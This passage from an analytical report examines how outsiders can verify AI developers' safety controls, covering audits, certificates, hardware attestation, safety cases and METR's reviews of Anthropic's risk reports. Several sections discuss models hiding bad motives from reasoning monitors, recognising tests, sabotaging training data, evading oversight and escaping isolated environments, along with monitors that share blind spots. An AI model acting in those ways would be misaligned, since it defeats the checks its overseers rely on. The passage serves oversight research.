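- The verifier can demand unredacted records and access to staff, and must describe any material limits on its access.
- Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings.
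- A verifier can lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

But the developer would still choose its verifier. For the yearly compliance audits, the FRONTIER Act bans financial interests between auditor and developer and payments that depend on the result, but an auditor could still hope to be rehired the next year. For the licensed verifiers, the bill leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to later regulations, which could require assignment by a third party or little more than disclosure. The bill also doesn't require a different verifier to carry out the extra assessments. In Gujarat, the back-checkers could never audit the plants they visited, so those plants were not clients they had to please.

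The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, because liability for one pandemic could bankrupt any of them. But this protection would leave loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work, and the credit rating agencies had little to fear from a penalty that might come years later.

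An overseer could test verifiers sooner by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. With the agreement of a few people at Larkfield, the overseer could send harmless test traffic through a connection that skips the classifier, then check whether the gap appears in the verifier's next report.

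## Attestation by signature, certificate and hardware

A verifier who finds a gap in Larkfield's controls reports it in a signed document, and customers who never see the evidence have to rely on the signature. Accountants call this kind of formal statement an attestation. Company executives also sign attestations, and computer engineers use the same word for evidence that a processor signs automatically. The three kinds of attestation are backed by very different evidence, so a customer needs to know which one a developer is offering.

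| | Management's statement | Practitioner's report or certificate | Machine evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical content | Our controls were effective at the end of the quarter | In our opinion, the controls met these criteria | This program, given this input, produced this output |
| Signer | The chief executive and chief financial officer | An accounting firm or certification body | A processor, using a key from the hardware vendor |
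| Evidence | Management's own evaluation and what staff tell it | Tests, documents and interviews | A measurement of the software as it loads |
| Who answers for an error | The executives, personally | The firm, which can lose a lawsuit or its licence | Nobody clearly, since the vendor vouches only for the hardware |

### What executives sign

The American model for executives' statements is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify every quarterly and annual report. They confirm that they have evaluated the company's controls and have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about any significant deficiency and any fraud by managers. Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether the controls over financial reporting are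 effective. Management can't call them effective if it has found a material weakness. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment, although most listed companies are now exempt, according to *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025). An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Having to sign personally gives executives a reason to ask questions. Many first have the managers below them sign for their own areas. If Larkfield's chief executive had to certify that every request passes through the classifier, the engineer in charge of partner connections would have to sign for the partners' apps, and would probably check them first.

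In accounting, these statements have often given no warning. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had corrected published accounts whose original errors came from weak controls. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports issued with the faulty accounts, and the share fell over the years. Most of the others had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

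Incentives seem to explain part of this. Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they needed to raise outside capital, were larger, or paid their auditors more for services other than auditing. Disclosure was more likely when the auditor put in more effort, and when the company had recently changed its auditor or brought in new managers, who can blame a weak control on their predecessors.

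Rice, Weber and Wu later studied 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, though 314 of those 525 explicitly acknowledged weaknesses. Among the companies that reported or acknowledged weaknesses, about 30% had given a warning, close to the earlier figure. The study also found that companies that had given a warning were more likely than silent ones to face class-action lawsuits and lose their executives after the correction. A manager who has disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later not to have known about it.

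More recent figures are no better. Cunningham cites research by the Center for Audit Quality on control reports from 2013 to 2022. Depending on the year, only 8% to 26% of the reports that preceded a material correction identified the issue behind it, while 50% to 60% identified it only afterwards. Cunningham was arguing to Congress that fewer companies should be subject to section 404(b), but the figures come from a body that represents auditors and has little reason to make control reports look bad.

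These studies don't show how often a clean control report is wrong. A company that finds a weakness, discloses it and repairs it before it causes an error doesn't have to correct its accounts, so it isn't in the sample. The law may also prevent some errors. Cunningham cites a study of companies just above and just below the size at which section 404(b) applies. Those above it relied less on the accounting estimates that managers can use to make profits look better.

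AI developers face weaker rules. Executives signed the White House accord, a promise about future conduct, but they don't have to certify later that their companies kept it. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith, and any penalty falls on the company. A chief executive at Larkfield who had never asked about the partners' apps could honestly say that all requests were filtered. A certification like the one in section 302 would at least require someone to check. It would work better if regulators also reduced penalties for companies that disclosed a weakness before an incident, since the accounting evidence suggests that companies can fare worse by disclosing a weakness than by staying silent.

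Cunningham also warns that companies come to design controls for "auditability rather than effectiveness". AI developers could easily do the same. A filter that blocks a fixed list of words produces tidy records and is simple to certify, while a more effective classifier makes judgements that are hard to document. An executive who could go to prison over the certificate might prefer the word list.

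### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

Business customers of American software companies commonly ask for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for these reports. The company's management describes its system and asserts that its controls meet a set of criteria. An accountant then examines that assertion and gives an opinion. Every report covers security, and the company may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the AICPA is revising the criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

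A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions. Suppose Larkfield had a Type 1 report dated 30 September. It could correctly describe a sound rule that all requests pass through the classifier, even though the partner's app started skipping the classifier the next day. A Type 2 report for October to December would be much more useful because the accountant would have to test whether the rule worked in practice.

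Even the Type 2 report might miss the app, because Larkfield's management writes the description that determines what the accountant examines. If the description covers only Larkfield's own website, the accountant can give a clean opinion without testing the partners' connections. A customer would have to read the description as well as the opinion to notice.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle the risks of its AI. Accredited certification bodies assess companies against the standard, as AARC-360's *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026) describes. Another organisation accredits the certifiers and can withdraw that status. In the United States, the accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according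 to the accounting firm Sensiba. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

To earn a certificate, Larkfield would have to assess its risks, assign people to manage them, audit itself and correct what it found. But it would also decide how much risk to accept. If it assessed the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, accepted a dangerously high figure and wrote down its reasons, a certifier could still find its management system satisfactory.

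### Certificates for AI agents

AIUC-1, a newer standard, covers individual AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 and updates it every quarter. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against it, says that AIUC runs thousands of adversarial scenarios against the agent and issues the certificate, while the auditor collects evidence and reports on it. AIUC retests the agent's behaviour each quarter. The auditor's evidence includes production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), which became an accredited assessor in November after AIUC watched it carry out an audit.

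In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that Desai describes as a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

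The combination is better than either part alone because it covers both whether a control ran and whether it stops an attack. But AIUC has an unusual number of roles. It develops the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. Selling insurance gives it a reason to be careful, because a bad certificate could cost it money. That incentive is strong for ordinary business losses but weak for a catastrophe, since no insurance policy would cover the full cost of a pandemic.

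### What the certificates leave out

AIUC-1 has one requirement on cyberattacks and another on catastrophic misuse, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*, a compliance template from the software vendor Aguardic. But the certificate applies to one agent or agent system, so it would be poor evidence about the company that trained the underlying model. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, obtained one for a tool that interviews KPMG staff to record their expertise. A KPMG representative quoted by CFO Dive called the certification "evidence of rigor" but added that it gave no immunity from risk.

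| Document | Subject | Time covered | Important matters outside its usual scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of controls over an information system | One date | Whether the model could help someone make a weapon |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of those controls | A period, often 6 or 12 months | The same, and how well the classifier withstands skilled attackers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's system for managing AI | Usually three years, with yearly audits | Whether the risk the company accepts is tolerable |
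| AIUC-1 | One agent or agent system | A year, with quarterly tests | The developer's unreleased models and its decisions to release them |

Some of these documents do bear on catastrophic risk. A SOC 2 report that covers the machines holding Larkfield's weights is useful evidence of how well the weights are protected from theft. The format would also suit safety controls quite well, because a Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found, along with the auditor's opinion. The main obstacle is that accountants have no agreed criteria for how much misuse a classifier must stop, and few of them have the skills to test one.

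A practitioner's signature also gives no assurance if the tests never took place. In May 2024 the SEC charged the accounting firm BF Borgers with fraud over audits and reviews that its clients had used in more than 1,500 filings. According to the SEC, staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and accepted a permanent ban on practising before the SEC.

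The PCAOB could inspect BF Borgers' work because the firm audited listed companies, but it does not inspect SOC 2 reports. Accounting firms review one another's SOC 2 work, and the AICPA has issued guidance to help reviewers identify risks in these engagements, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A buyer who wants more than the certificate can ask the practitioner how many people worked on the examination, for how long, and what exceptions they found.

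### Evidence signed by a processor

An accountant who reads Larkfield's logs has to trust that its staff produced them honestly. Machine evidence from a trusted execution environment can reduce this need for trust. Such an environment is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change what runs inside. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running inside it.

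Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this technology to test AI models without either side having to reveal its secrets. At Larkfield, such a test would go like this:

1. The hardware measures the testing program as it loads. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that nobody can extract. It also signs a fresh encryption key that the program has just created inside the sealed environment.
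3. Larkfield and the examiner each verify the signature with the vendor's public key. They also compare the hash with that of the program they agreed to use, and stop if the two differ.
4. Larkfield encrypts its model and the examiner encrypts the test requests, so that only the sealed environment can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test and releases the score. The hardware signs a statement that ties this score to the hashes of the model, the testing program and the requests, and the statement goes into a public log.

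In the same design, the model runs in a sealed environment, which first checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer then comes with signed evidence of which model produced it. If Larkfield had built its classifier into the attested program, answers that skipped the classifier would have arrived without valid evidence. Customers of the partner's app could have noticed the gap in October if their software checked the evidence and rejected answers without it. The examiner wouldn't have needed to sample the logs to find it.

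The prototype was slow. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and compared the sealed environment with other hardware:

| | Sealed environment | Same number of processor cores, unsealed | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (pieces of words) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
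| Score on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Using ordinary processors instead of a graphics processor multiplied the cost by about 22, and the sealing roughly doubled it again. The team had to compress the model to fit it into memory. This probably explains much of the lower score, since the compressed model did about as badly outside the sealed environment. At this speed, Larkfield's monthly test of 2,000 requests would take a little over six days and cost $58, assuming 500 tokens per request. The cost is trivial and the delay is tolerable, at least for a model this small.

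Model size is a more serious obstacle. The largest models run across many graphics processors, which the technology available to Schnabl and colleagues didn't support. They expect a production version on suitable graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. A developer could test a compressed version and have the hardware attest that it came from the full model. But an examiner would still need evidence that the two behave alike, because compression might change which dangerous requests a model refuses.

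Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype was Amazon's cloud business. Running the test on several vendors' hardware would let each reader choose whom to trust, but a flaw in any one of them could then leak the model or the test. In 2025, researchers demonstrated practical physical attacks on trusted execution environments. Such attacks matter more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because the company being audited may own the machines and have physical access to them at any time. An attestation identifies the software version, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws, but not those with a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

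### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a processor. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. Larkfield would first publish a commitment to its model's weights, which hides them from outsiders and prevents Larkfield from substituting different weights later. It would then publish a test score with a proof that the committed weights produce that score.

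*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a version in which the auditor sees the model's architecture, the test material, the commitment and the claimed score, but not the weights or the intermediate calculations. The auditor doesn't have to run the test again. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies a similar method to single answers. Its prototype, ZK-DeepSeek, adapts the large Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 so that a user can check that an answer came from the committed model. The proof stays the same size however large the model is.

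Such proofs are easy to check but take a lot of time and computing power to produce. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI models in use, finds that for frontier models this overhead is still orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. None of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs. For the next few years, trusted hardware looks like the more practical choice for large models, despite its weaknesses.

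Both methods prove which program ran, but not that the test was a good one. If the examiner's 2,000 requests are all crude questions that any filter would block, the hardware will still put a valid signature on a score of 100%. A reader may trust that score too much, because a cryptographic signature looks more scientific than an accountant's opinion.

The problem gets worse when a developer knows the test in advance. In an experiment in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a model received a valid cryptographic certificate for more than 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The paper also reviews nine published schemes and finds six at least partly open to such cheating. Its remedy is to keep the test data independent of the model and its training. Larkfield would have to commit to its weights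 before seeing the requests, and the examiner could not safely reuse them. An examiner who uses no cryptography should follow the same rule.

### How long an attestation stays true

Larkfield's engineers might update the classifier every week. If AIUC or another tester returns once a quarter, the version it tested runs for one week out of thirteen, and for the other twelve customers use something that nobody outside the company has tested. Most updates will probably be improvements. But suppose each one has a 2% chance of seriously breaking a sound control, and that nobody notices until the next examination. The chance that the control is still sound after n updates is:

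0.98^n

After three months the chance is 77%, and after a year it is 35%. A customer who wanted at least 90% confidence could rely on the result for only five weeks. The 2% figure is invented, but an examiner could estimate the real one from Larkfield's record of faulty updates and use it to set an expiry date.

Accountants have a rather weak solution to the same problem. When the period covered by a SOC 2 report has ended and the next report isn't ready, companies commonly send customers a "bridge letter" in which management states that nothing important has changed. For those months, the customer gets management's statement instead of the independent opinion it asked for.

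Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want findings to lapse automatically when an important condition fails. Larkfield's examiner might specify that the opinion on the classifier holds only while:

- the classifier and the main model are versions that the examiner has tested, or differ from them only in ways that the examiner has agreed are minor;
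- every connection through which customers reach the model is on the examiner's list;
- the classifier's log and the count of answered requests agree each day to within 0.1%;
- nobody has reported a universal jailbreak that remains open.

Machine evidence is well suited to the condition about versions, because any change to the software changes its hash. Used alone, it would be too strict, since correcting a spelling mistake in the program would end the attestation just as removing the classifier would. It would also be too lenient, because a new jailbreak can make the classifier useless without any change to its code. Some of the conditions therefore have to concern events outside the company.

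When a condition fails, someone has to investigate. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors review major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, as they occur. They would reserve periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as settings and the live system's behaviour. Larkfield might have a full examination each year and a review lasting a few days after each new model. An automated system could also send a small set of test requests through each partner's connection every night.

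Monitoring can keep an opinion valid for considerably longer. If it caught 80% of the bad updates immediately and Larkfield repaired them at once, only 0.4% of updates would leave a lasting fault. The chance that the control was still sound after a quarter would rise from 77% to 95%. But the nightly requests need to be replaced regularly, because Larkfield can read everything that reaches its servers and could tune the classifier to requests it has already seen. Someone independent also has to run or test the monitoring.

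Customers also need to hear when an opinion has lapsed. If a listed American company concludes that investors should no longer rely on its published accounts, it has four business days to file a public notice. The White House accord has no equivalent, so a developer could keep quoting a favourable opinion for months after its conditions had failed. Larkfield's examiner could publish the current status of each opinion on its website without explaining how to exploit any fault. The opinion on the classifier would then have been suspended in October, on the day the partner's new connection opened and before anyone knew that requests through it were skipping the filter.

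## Estimating the risk that remains after controls are examined

Suppose Larkfield's examiner has current findings on every control. The classifier blocked 96% of the test requests, every release form had two signatures, and the isolated environment stopped all 59 escape attempts. A director who reads this will still want to know how likely Larkfield's model is to help somebody cause a disaster next year. No single finding gives that probability, and the examiner can't add the findings together because they measure different things.

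### From findings to a safety case

Safety engineers connect findings like these in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind's staff write before releasing a dangerous model. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. A good safety case also records its defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim if justified.

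Larkfield's main claim might be that its model will not significantly help anyone make a nerve agent between January and March. The argument is that an attacker can get such help only through the live service or from a stolen copy of the weights, and that Larkfield's controls cover both. It depends on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every request passes through the classifier | The classifier's log matches the count of answered requests | Engineers may connect a new partner's app without the classifier |
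| The classifier stops nearly all dangerous requests | Results from 2,000 test requests and two weeks of expert attacks | Attackers may know a trick that the testers didn't |
| Reviewers suspend the other accounts before users can act | Response times for 50 fake accounts that the examiner planted | Requests that fool the classifier may also fool the reviewers |
| Nobody outside Larkfield has the weights | Access records and a practice break-in | Someone may have copied the weights before the records began |

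The examiner also has to test whether these four claims together prove the main claim. All four could be true and the main claim still false if there were a third way to reach the model. Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own controls. Its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A safety case that considered only customers would have missed this gap and still looked complete.

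### Measuring confidence in the argument

Suppose the examiner is 95% sure of each of Larkfield's four claims. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four claims are true is 0.95^4, or 81%. If the examiner doesn't know how the doubts are related, the cautious method is to add up the four 5% doubts, which leaves at least an 80% chance that all the claims are true. In a case with twenty such claims, the chance that all of them are true would be only 36%, even with independent doubts.

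The 95% is itself hard to justify. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on an argument that a model was too weak to help much with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but it exposed problems, and fixing them improved the case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models act as a panel of experts who compare their reasons and revise their answers. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

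A reproducible estimate can still be wrong, especially if every member of the panel is a copy of the same model. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) found little evidence that any published method of calculating confidence worked in practice, and showed that such methods could give implausible results. Larkfield's examiner would do better to use the numbers to find the weakest claim than to put "81% confident" on the front of the report.

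### What METR accepted and disputed in 2025

Anthropic's risk reports are the most developed public example of this kind of argument, and METR has reviewed several of them. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would autonomously take harmful actions that later led to a catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible.

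The case included three general claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic also examined nine routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each claim on the quality of its reasoning, the adequacy of its information and whether METR agreed with it. METR accepted that the overall risk was low, that none of the nine routes added much to it, and that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. It only "mostly" agreed with the other two general claims, and it raised three significant objections:

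- Anthropic expected a model with a bad motive to reveal it somewhere in its written reasoning. METR thought that a model could learn in training to act on such a motive without writing about it.
- A model might also recognise a test without writing that it had. This would weaken Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, on which the case relied heavily.
- Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. If poisoning the training data were easy, the model's weakness at complex tasks would give little protection.

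METR still considered serious hidden misbehaviour unlikely, mainly because of experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. This was a reasonable judgement in 2025, but the case for it was bound to weaken as models improved.

The review also led Anthropic to correct one of its answers. METR had asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including some about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, which makes monitoring less reliable. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR managed to interview only one employee to check the company's other answers, and it could not verify Anthropic's estimates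 of the computing power used for each model.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the weaknesses before the report became public. The fixes improved the argument, but the published version makes the company's first attempt look stronger than it was.

### The 2026 risk reports

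Anthropic's February 2026 report extended the argument to the risk that AI could automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that this part didn't adequately support its conclusion. Some of the evidence came from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR's own research has found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, long before it could do all the work alone.

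The next report came out on 14 August and covered the situation on 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company treats this risk as the sum of three parts: misbehaviour it knows about, unknown misbehaviour that is widespread, and unknown misbehaviour that appears only in particular situations. For each part, it considers:

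Risk = chance that the problem exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that controls fail to stop

Nobody can measure these quantities directly, so Anthropic argues for a verbal rating of each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines some of these ratings when it calls widespread and severe unknown misalignment "very unlikely". It bases this rating on four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic rates the problem "unlikely" on two of these arguments and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

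Four moderately strong checks can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the problem. A model without the problem would pass all four checks, while a model with it would pass each check a third of the time. If the checks are independent, four passes reduce the chance that the model has the problem to 0.3%. But if a model with the problem also has a 5% chance of being able to fool all four checks, that chance falls only to 1.5%, about five times as high.

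Anthropic recognises this problem. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to evade oversight, and it acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one did. According to Mowshowitz, the claims together would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. The adjustment is sensible, but a reader cannot tell how large it was.

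In October, METR published a short review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but redacted nothing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises the result as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. Because METR saw no other evidence, its agreement shows that the argument seemed sound to an outsider but does not confirm the facts in it.

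### Why METR thought the August report understated acceleration

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company plans to make its models harder to steal and its internal AI development easier to monitor before it reaches that threshold. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

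METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

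The public sentence may have been true, but it left out most of the uncertainty. If an estimate of 1.97 could easily be wrong by 0.3 in either direction, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic had some reason to put the chance lower, but hardly low enough to justify not mentioning it. For the same reason, an examiner at Larkfield who measured a block rate of 95.1% against a target of 95% would have to report the margin of error.

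In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The threshold serves as an early warning, so this disagreement did not change the conclusion that the risk was low. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on observations of its current models.

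### Audit risk and residual risk

METR could be right about every claim in a risk report and the models could still be dangerous. Accountants have a formula for the chance that an auditor is wrong:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In this formula, inherent risk is the chance that a claim would be materially false if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. Multiplying the three gives the chance that the claim is materially false and the auditor approves it.

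Larkfield claims that every request passes through the classifier. Suppose there is a 50% chance that engineers connect some app incorrectly during the year, and a 40% chance that Larkfield's own checks on new connections miss the mistake. An examiner who wants an audit risk of at most 5% can accept a detection risk of 25%, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the examiner has no evidence that Larkfield's checks work, the examiner sets control risk at 100%. The acceptable detection risk then falls to 10%, so the examiner has to test more.

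This formula doesn't include residual risk. Suppose Larkfield claims that its classifier blocks half of all dangerous requests, and a thorough examiner confirms this. The audit risk is close to zero, but half of all dangerous requests still get through. A careless examination of an excellent classifier would leave high audit risk and low residual risk.

However, audit risk does affect how much residual risk a reader should expect. Suppose a report puts the number of dangerous requests that succeed at 20 a month. If there is a 5% chance that the report is badly wrong and the true number is 500, the expected number is:

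0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 500 = 44

More than half of the expected harm comes from the small chance that the examiner made a mistake.

### When controls fail together

Assessors often estimate residual risk by multiplying the failure rates of several controls. Suppose attackers make 10,000 harmful attempts on Larkfield's model in a year. The classifier misses 1% of them, which leaves 100. Monitoring misses 10% of those 100, so 10 attempts succeed.

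The first estimate assumes that the classifier and monitoring fail independently. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 attempts the classifier misses will always escape monitoring too, perhaps because they come from patient experts who write like ordinary chemists. Those 20 succeed, and so do 8 of the other 80, because monitoring misses 10% of them. The total is 28, nearly three times the first estimate of 10.

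The examiner could easily overlook this. If monitoring always misses those 20 attempts and misses 10% of the other 9,980, its overall miss rate is 10.2%. A test on a random sample of harmful attempts would almost certainly not distinguish that from 10%. The examiner has to test the monitoring on the requests that get past the classifier, where its miss rate is 28%.

When software engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program to improve reliability, they found that such shared failures were common. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which students wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Across a million test cases, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are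 harder than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes in the same places.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, expressed the effect mathematically. For two controls it is:

Chance that both fail = (first failure rate × second failure rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when both controls tend to miss the same attempts. It can also be negative, when each control tends to catch the attempts the other misses, and the pair then misses fewer attempts than it would if the controls were independent. Larkfield could aim for this by having its classifier read the text of requests while its monitoring covers payments, account histories and request timing. Two language models reading the same text would probably share more of their mistakes.

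Anthropic has two layers of monitoring for the AI agents that work inside the company. The first checks actions before the agents carry them out, and the second reviews records afterwards. In August 2026 the first layer blocked about one in 47,000 decisions, out of more than a billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The second flagged one or two in every thousand transcripts, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers.

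These figures are alarm rates. A low alarm rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot, so it can't replace a miss rate in a calculation like Larkfield's. To estimate what gets past both layers, somebody has to plant bad actions and count how many each layer misses and how many both miss. Deliberate attacks on the monitors are also useful. METR reports two such three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, and both uncovered previously unreported vulnerabilities.

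### Failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing

For the worst harms, even 10 successes a year may be far too many, and a developer might want to show that a control fails less than once in a million attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million random trials with no failures. Larkfield could send that many requests to its classifier, but it could hardly write three million realistic attacks or have experts decide which ones were dangerous.

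Aircraft engineers faced this problem earlier. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, so engineers aim for fewer than one per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate that software meets this target. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even testing a thousand copies at once would take more than a century.

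Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea that a developer could avoid the problem by combining two weaker controls. Two layers that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would together fail once in a million only if they fail independently, and engineers would need about as much testing to demonstrate independence at that level as they would for the complete system.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a clean record allows someone to predict. Suppose the examiner begins with no idea of a control's failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next m trials will also be clean is:

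(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean trials, the examiner should therefore give only about a 50% chance to another 1,000 clean ones. The chance of a further million clean trials is about 0.1%. A clean record supports predicting roughly as many further clean trials as it already contains. Other kinds of evidence help, such as good development practices, experience with similar products and mathematical proof, but Littlewood and Strigini didn't think anyone could combine them to justify a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

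### When the argument itself is wrong

If testing cannot demonstrate a very low risk, the developer has to rely on an argument, and the argument may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an estimate of a tiny risk is really an estimate of the risk if the argument is sound. The total is:

Risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

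Suppose Larkfield's safety case puts the chance that an agent escapes from the isolated environment at one in a million per attempt. There is a 1% chance that the case is flawed, and if so the risk is one in a thousand. Then:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is about eleven in a million, and ten of those eleven come from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Making the environment ten times stronger according to that same argument would hardly change the total, so Larkfield would do more good by checking the argument for flaws.

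Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into mistakes of theory, of modelling and of calculation. Their examples include the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, in which the bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the expected 6 or so. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert, but it added greatly to the explosion, and repeating their calculations would not have revealed the mistake.

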